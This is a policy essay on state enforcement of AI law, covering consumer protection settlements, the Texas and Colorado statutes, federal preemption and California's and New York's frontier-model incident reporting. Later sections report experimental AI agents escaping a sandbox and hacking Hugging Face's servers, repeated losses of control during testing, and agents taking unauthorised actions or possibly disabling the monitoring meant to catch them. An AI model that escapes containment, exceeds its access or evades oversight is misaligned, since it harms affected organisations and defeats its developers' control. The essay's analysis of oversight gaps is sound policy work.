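Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most also forbid unfair ones. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies, for example if it causes serious harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid. In many states the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

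A typical case proceeds as follows:

1. The office hears of a possible problem from a complaint, a news report, a former employee or another state.
2. It sends the company a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers or sworn testimony before the state has filed a lawsuit. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand.
3. Staff compare what the company told customers with what its records show.
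4. The two sides negotiate. The company usually promises to change its conduct, often without admitting fault, and may pay a penalty.
5. If the talks fail, the attorney general can sue.

The power to demand records is especially useful with AI because it can reveal figures the public never sees, such as how often a hiring tool rejects women. But someone in the attorney general's office has to know what to ask for. A request for every document about a model may produce a million pages, while a request for its list of inputs and last three test reports might produce fifty pages, which a lawyer and a technologist can read in a day.

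States can also bring cases jointly, which lets a small office take on a company it could not afford to fight alone. One or two offices usually lead, and each state settles under its own law, as the three states in the Illuminate case did. In October 2026, eight states jointly sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy 2026, *New York State Bans ‘Unsafe’ Chatbots for Kids*).

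Most investigations end in a settlement, so judges seldom decide how the older laws apply to AI. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, though lawyers for other companies read the terms closely.

### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company a live feed of patient data, according to HIPAA Journal. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes marketing that promised to write notes so that doctors and nurses would not have to.

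Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (the same figure), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

A hospital would have struggled to check that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000. Under the 3/n rule that applies to Utah's prescriptions, a tester would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95 percent confident of that rate. At two minutes per summary, that would take 10,000 hours. The result would also depend on the definition of "severe". If a summary wrongly says that a patient has no allergies and a nurse notices in time, one tester might classify the error as severe and another as minor.

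Texas investigators concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The Texas Attorney General announced this finding without giving a supporting calculation. Pieces denied that it had broken the law or misstated its error rate.

The two sides negotiated a settlement and filed it in a state court in late August 2024, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Under its terms, which last five years unless the parties end them early, Pieces has to:

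- define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculates the result, or hire an independent auditor, as Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, reports
- tell customers about the product's limits and the ways in which its use could cause harm
- make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the output.

Pieces paid nothing under the settlement. Texas law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). If a court had counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, the maximum would have been $40,000, which is probably less than the investigation cost. A court might instead have counted each advertisement as a violation. The settlement makes a second case against Pieces easier, because Texas law treats a breach of such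 an agreement as initial evidence that the company violated the consumer protection act.

The terms set no minimum accuracy and left the product in use. They gave hospitals more of the information they needed to judge it, which was also the aim of the federal disclosure rules for predictive tools. But Texas could act because Pieces had published a precise error rate. The state would have found it much harder to prove deception by a competitor that had a worse error rate but advertised only "reliable summaries".

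### A lender's model in Massachusetts

In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over the software and rules it used to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The case concerned the model's effect on applicants, regardless of what the company had advertised.

The model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college as an input. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and credit history, but one attended a college where 3 percent of borrowers default and the other attended a college where 12 percent do. The second applicant gets a lower score because more borrowers from that college default. The state alleged that this input put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

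Earnest also had a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The state also alleged that the company had not tested its models for unequal results, had trained them on inconsistent human decisions, and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Under the settlement, Earnest must adopt written controls on its AI, test its models for unfair results, and report to the attorney general.

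Campbell's office relied on the state's consumer protection law and on fair lending law. A lender could reply that a college's default rate helps predict repayment. Because the case settled, no judge had to weigh that benefit against the unequal effect or consider whether a fairer input would have worked as well.

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes from the Pieces case that states do not need new legislation to regulate AI, and the Massachusetts case supports that conclusion. A new law can still help an attorney general learn of problems sooner by requiring companies to keep records, notify the people affected or report their own failures. The Texas and Colorado laws differ greatly in how much of this they require.

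### Texas forbids harmful intentions

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. A much broader bill, H.B. 1709, had failed (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *What's Next for State AI Regulation*). The act mainly forbids companies from developing or using AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide or crime, discriminating unlawfully, or producing sexual images of children.

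Intent to discriminate is hard to prove, and under the act, unequal results for different groups are not enough to show it. So Texas could not use the act to bring a case like the one against Earnest unless investigators found evidence, perhaps in an email, that the lender wanted to exclude a group.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The office has to provide an online complaint form, and it can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs, performance measures and known limits only after receiving a complaint. This limits the power, because customers are unlikely to detect a company's use of software and even less likely to detect its intentions. The older consumer protection law does not tie investigations to complaints, so it may remain more useful.

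Before suing, the attorney general has to give the company 60 days to fix the violation and explain in writing what it has changed. A company can also have a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing or follows a recognised federal framework for managing AI risk, so companies benefit from looking for faults.

### Colorado's law, its delays and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether or not it was intended, in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, they also had to assess the effects of high-risk systems, explain decisions to consumers, and notify the attorney general of known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. Through that last duty, the state could have learned of problems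 without a complaint.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signed the law, which was to take effect in February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Legislators moved the start to 30 June 2026 |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law |
| 24 April 2026 | The U.S. Justice Department moved to join xAI's side |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court paused enforcement |
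| 14 May 2026 | Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 26 October 2026 | The attorney general held a hearing on draft rules |

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement for the state's AI Act on 1 May and passed it 11 days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

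Colorado requires deployers to tell people when they use software that will materially influence a decision about education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the software's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, and both must keep records for at least three years.

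| | Texas act | Colorado's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Not to develop or use AI with certain harmful intentions | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Time to fix a violation | 60 days | 60 days until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $12,000 if the company could have fixed it, $200,000 if not | $20,000 |
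| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In Colorado, a company that fixes a violation in time avoids a penalty, but the attorney general can still ask a court to order it not to repeat the violation. Virginia's privacy law does not allow the attorney general to seek such an order after a timely fix. Neither approach does much to help someone who lost a job or a flat because of the original violation.

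### The dispute over Colorado's rules

The main dispute is about when software "materially influences" a decision. New York City's similar test lets employers decide privately that they are exempt. Colorado's October draft instead includes a presumption against the company. For example, if a lender's software recommends rejecting an applicant and a loan officer sees the recommendation before rejecting the applicant, the state presumes that the software materially influenced the decision. The lender can rebut this with evidence, such as records showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

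*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) presents the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection that this confuses correlation with causation. If the software and the officer are both accurate, they will often agree. The objection is logically correct, but the lender has the records that would show what the officer did, and the applicant does not. It seems reasonable to make the lender produce them, provided that the state accepts ordinary working records and does not demand a long written explanation for every loan.

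The Chamber's complaint about data sources is stronger. The draft would make deployers name each source of personal data, and would presume that they know where their vendors' data came from. A small employer may have no practical way to trace data through a vendor and two brokers. EPIC, a privacy organisation that testified at the October hearing, says consumer groups want stricter rules.

Businesses also asked for more time. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, replied that the office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind the office or define "egregious" and "intentional". The Chamber wants at least 12 months after the rules are final before the first duties take effect.

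### Who would enforce the two laws

Colorado has provided money to write the rules but none for investigations. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) puts the appropriation at $46,190, less than the total of three maximum penalties, which covers 0.4 of an assistant attorney general's post for one year. After the rulemaking, the attorney general's office will handle complaints with existing resources, including its five-post technology unit. Legislators did not simply refuse a larger request, because an earlier estimate of $100,403 and 0.8 of a post fell after the attorney general's department supplied new information, according to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026).

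The 2024 law came with no new money for any agency. State bodies that expected to have to comply with it also received little. The *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) reports that the courts asked for seven posts and received half a post. They made the request partly because probation staff use software that assigns risk scores.

In June 2024, Texas started a privacy and security enforcement initiative that covered AI companies, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). The state has also been hiring technical experts for privacy cases, but it is unclear how many of them work on the new AI act.

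A separate Colorado law on chatbots, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, may give the attorney general's office more information for what it spends. Chatbot operators will have to send the attorney general an annual report, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Staff can compare the reports and look for companies that filed nothing, without waiting for a user to complain.

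### The federal challenge

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate made the ban a condition on federal funds, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The dispute did not follow party lines. Cooper and colleagues list Polis, a Democrat whose state had the best-known AI law, among the moratorium's supporters, while the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed it. Republicans in Congress tried again to block state enforcement that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

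President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to restrict broadband programme money and other grants to states with AI laws. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That exception appears to cover much of what attorneys general already do.

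The order cannot cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the administration is relying on presidential power and lawsuits because it has no statute from Congress that displaces state rules. The administration still has to persuade a judge that a particular state law is invalid.

The Justice Department intervened in a challenge to a state AI law for the first time when it moved to join xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

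Colorado has since dropped the duty of care, so much of this argument may no longer apply. But if a court accepted the first part broadly, cases like the one against Earnest could also become harder to bring. The administration kept citing the old law after its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July specifically mentioned the old law.

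Companies could also argue that state AI laws interfere with trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat was sold in the state, even though most of the costs fell on farmers elsewhere. A company challenging an AI law would probably have to show more than the expense of complying with it from another state.

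Only Congress could settle the matter quickly. Its members produced several proposals in 2026, none of which had become law by early December:

- A House draft in June, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with federal duties for developers of the most advanced models and a narrower override of state law. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed it, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.
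- Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

### Fifty sets of rules

The administration's main policy argument is that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", in the words of the order quoted in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order says this is particularly hard on start-ups. A firm of ten people might well decide not to sell in Colorado.

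The argument for national rather than state rules is strongest for how companies train and test general-purpose models. A developer releases essentially the same model everywhere, so one strict state can in effect set the rule for the country, and conflicting test requirements would add cost without much extra safety. The argument is weaker for decisions about loans, jobs and housing. Lenders, employers and landlords already follow different state laws on these decisions, and using software to make them does not obviously change the case for local rules.

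States also argue that Congress has repeatedly proposed to override their laws without agreeing on what should replace them. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium. Their objection would be weaker against a federal law that imposed real duties and funded their enforcement, and Public Knowledge's change of position suggests that some opponents would give up state laws in return for such a law. A federal law could also set minimum standards and let states add to them, though companies would still face some of the variation they complain about.

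### What the uncertainty has done

Colorado weakened its law only partly because of the lawsuit. Polis and others had called for changes since 2024, and the legislature had twice failed to agree on them. But legislators passed the replacement less than five weeks after xAI sued, so the case probably made a deal more urgent.

The April order also affects the replacement law, because it stops the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law or any law that amends it until the rules are complete and the court has ruled, according to the legislative staff. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI agreed to wait for the final rules before asking the court to block the law. Violations up to 14 days after the court decides that request are protected from penalties and investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as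 Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Companies could therefore have duties under the law from 1 January 2027 but no immediate prospect of a penalty for ignoring them. Jenner & Block describes the promise not to enforce as protecting xAI, which might leave other companies exposed, but the legislative staff describe a general pause. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) also reported in October that enforcement was suspended. Only the court can settle the question, so deployers have to plan without an answer.

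This rewards companies that wait. In spring 2026 Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* advised employers to prepare as though the old law would take effect on 30 June, while watching for a ruling that might relieve them of it. An employer that paid for impact assessments on this advice did work that Colorado no longer requires, while one that did nothing saved the money, faced no penalty, and may be slower to prepare next time.

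The state has also lost evidence. Under the original timetable, companies would have been notifying the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination since February 2026, and officials could by now have weighed those notices against the cost of producing them. The replacement law requires the attorney general to report on enforcement every year from January 2028, but the first reports may have little to cover.

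Other states are still legislating. Levy's June article quotes the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director as saying that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite the executive order. But they have moved away from broad laws on bias and towards narrower ones. On 28 October New York's governor signed a law against unsafe companion chatbots for children. It lets the attorney general seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data.

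Laws to protect children are popular with both parties and fall within the White House's announced exception, so they are safer for a legislature worried about a federal lawsuit. Parents can also read a chatbot's messages and complain about them. As states retreat from broad laws, attorneys general are left to address hidden scoring by lenders and employers with their older powers and cases like the one in Massachusetts.

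## California and New York as overseers of frontier AI developers

Many AI tools used by lenders, hospitals and employers run on general-purpose models from a handful of companies, known as frontier developers. California and New York have passed laws aimed at these developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law follows the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

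### What the laws require

Both laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Those companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

The New York terms below come from Chip Dispatch and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the California deadlines.

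| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | The same |
| Large developers | Also publish a safety framework | Also publish a safety framework and register with the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Department of Financial Services |
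| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In the safety framework, a company explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

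SB 53 does not set a particular standard for these disclosures, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. But California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little, just as a Texas vendor is safer advertising "reliable summaries" than a precise error rate.

The threshold for coverage may also become outdated quickly. Officials can apply a computing-power threshold without judging how dangerous a model is, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. California's Department of Technology can recommend that the legislature make changes.

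### The offices that receive the reports

Cal OES coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. It also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so some of its staff understand computer intrusions, but evaluating AI models is new work for it. It is unclear how many employees it has assigned to SB 53 or what it spends on them.

Large developers also have to send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Cal OES therefore learns about some risks before a model reaches the public, but it sees only the company's summary, not the underlying tests.

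New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and since 2017 has required them to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, only seven weeks after Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

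The size and budget of both New York teams are also unclear. Hochul has put $55 million into an AI research centre at a state university, but that money is not for supervising companies.

### What happens to an incident report

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent inside its own network. The agent escapes, disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. This is a critical safety incident in both states because the developer lost control of a frontier model and someone died as a result. In California, the report would go through these steps:

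1. The developer files the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If other patients are still in danger, it has to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.
2. The form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack. The hospital, or anyone else, can also file a report.
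3. Cal OES staff review it. They may share it with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.
4. The attorney general can investigate and sue if the developer broke the law.
5. Cal OES includes the incident in an annual report that combines incidents and leaves out identifying details.

Journalists and the patient's family could not get the developer's report from the state, because SB 53 exempts it from public records law. New York has a similar exemption. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how the agent broke in could help someone repeat the attack. But the exemption would also keep the report from outside researchers, who found the faults in Epic's sepsis model and New York's bias audits.

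Cal OES would also have little ability to check a developer's report. SB 53 does not require the developer to attach computer logs, and it gives Cal OES no power to inspect the model or question the engineers. The attorney general can demand records, but only with some reason for suspicion. A worried engineer may be the most likely person to provide that reason, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

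The deadline also favours a company with poor monitoring, because the 15 days start when it discovers the incident. SB 53 mainly penalises developers for failing to make required disclosures, making false statements or breaking their own commitments. A developer that reported the death on time and had followed its framework might owe no penalty under the act, though the family could still sue.

### The hack that fell below the threshold

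The law's first major test came in July 2026. Experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

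Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nothing suggests that the damage approached the law's $1 billion threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either. New York's definitions appear to have the same gap.

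California's SB 53 leaves out most near misses, which often reveal a danger with little harm. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite an analysis by Gomez and colleagues that found the act has no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no way to escalate an incident because the harm would be irreversible. A developer could repeatedly lose control of its agents without having to report it to the state, as long as nobody was hurt.

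In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no other major AI company had called for changes to the act.

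OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems, because no outside organisation's data was at risk. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls. A reporting duty for those cases would be more useful, since an agent that can take over its developer's systems may be able to disable the monitoring meant to catch it.

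The government has not published the number of incident reports developers filed in 2026. Cal OES's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety, because the year's best-known incident did not qualify for reporting. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

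### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The state took almost four years to reach its settlement with Illuminate, but the two timelines are not directly comparable because a lawsuit is only the start of a case.

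The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers a whole community. California courts have applied the concept to lead paint, but applying it to AI model testing would be new.

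The complaint also shows that a subpoena can produce little information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says the company would not describe all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The figure is hard to interpret without those details, since some losses of control may have been trivial. The rate also depends on how many tests OpenAI ran.

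OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. These steps are a fair defence against the charge of secrecy, but the reply is less persuasive on the main allegation, since other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI's testing was safe.

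The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count far more violations if it treated each misleading statement as a separate one. Bonta has also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, and either requirement could cost much more.

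On the day Bonta sued, Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, told a Reuters conference that his agency was considering suing AI companies that break state rules. Schroeder (2026) quotes him in *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules* as saying "There is no AI exception" to state licensing laws, which cover professions from medicine to banking. His warning concerned older rules, like those Pennsylvania used against Character.AI, rather than SB 53.

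Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI over the attack. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although the agents had escaped from internal testing. An office with a technologist might have caught this mistake, which matters legally because developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, not when they test one.

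### What it takes to check a safety claim

The best recent example of an outside check is a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals the company did not intend. METR published its assessment of this claim on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

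California alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. If so, a state official who tested only the public version of ChatGPT might have found no problems and learned little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A private reviewer sees unpublished material only if the developer agrees to share it, and California's experience suggests that even a subpoena may not be enough to obtain it. Reviewers also need enough experience with AI models to judge whether a test would have caught a model hiding its behaviour. Few people can do this, and AI companies can pay them far more than the $110,000 that Virginia's legislative staff proposed for a technologist. A government body with the right staff can still find problems. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action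 against real systems and people during ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Developers now release new models every few months, so by the time a state finishes a thorough review, many customers may have already replaced the model it reviewed. A state could reduce the delay by requiring developers to give it access to models before release, but SB 53 does not do this.

Other governments have also struggled to connect expertise to enforcement. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and other jurisdictions, plus the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Almost every body set up to evaluate models lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally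 required developers to have their models evaluated.

The study excludes the United States, but California has a similar division. Cal OES receives the reports but cannot punish anyone, while the attorney general can sue but may not know what to look for. Separating the roles has some advantages. American pilots report safety problems more freely because their confidential reports go to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which could suspend their licences. But NASA's analysts understand aircraft and pass on warnings that the regulator can use, and there is no clear evidence that Cal OES has comparable expertise in AI.

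### Paying private experts to check

Governments could get that expertise by having developers pay for it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the required outcome, such as a limit on how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways to test for it. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of regulators that failed.

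A lighter approach would offer developers legal protection if they voluntarily hire licensed verifiers. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a safe harbour, meaning a defence against some injury lawsuits. The bill stalled in the state Senate.

Private verifiers could pay market salaries and update their tests without waiting for a legislature. They could also examine trade secrets under contract, which might make developers more willing to share them. A state office would then need only enough expertise to supervise a few verifiers, rather than to test every model itself.

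One objection is that verifiers would compete to be lenient, because a developer with a launch date to meet will prefer a verifier that rejects almost no models to one that rejects a fifth of them. New York's bias auditors, whom employers choose and pay, do not appear to have published any failed audits.

Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just inside the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors became about 80 percent less likely to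 report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution.

A state could copy most of this by collecting fees from developers, assigning the verifier itself, repeating a sample of the tests and banning verifiers from selling other services to the companies they check. But methods for testing whether a model will deceive its developer are less settled than methods for measuring a chimney's emissions, where a technician can expect similar results from a second measurement. Two honest verifiers could therefore disagree, and a lenient one could defend its choice of tests. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified verifiers, and there may be only a few.

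The safe harbour could also prevent people from suing a developer over harm from a danger that the verifier missed. A safer rule would treat certification as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Certification would then be less valuable to developers, and fewer would probably volunteer for it. But the tests are so immature that the prospect of more volunteers does not seem to justify broad immunity.

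### Whether the work belongs to Washington

National oversight of frontier models would spare developers conflicting state rules. It would also suit the risk, because a model that could help build a weapon threatens every state equally. Federal evaluators can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials rarely see, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. It makes little sense for fifty state emergency offices to try to build the same testing capacity.

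To limit duplicate reporting, California's SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a suitable federal incident reporting standard in place of its own. States could also limit duplication without Congress. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States with no frontier AI law could then use a developer's detailed report.

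The federal government has not taken on oversight of frontier developers, which weakens the argument for handling it nationally. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, as of October, developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. The FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers, but an investigation does not create a standing duty to report incidents. If a court or Congress struck down the state laws now, developers would lose their main binding U.S. duties to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and there is no federal equivalent.

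The federal and state governments could divide the work according to what each does well. A national body could test models for dangerous abilities and set the reporting rules. State attorneys general could still sue companies that lied about their safeguards, as they do companies that lie about any other product. Until Congress creates such a body, California could improve its own system cheaply by requiring reports of near misses and letting Cal OES demand the logs behind them.
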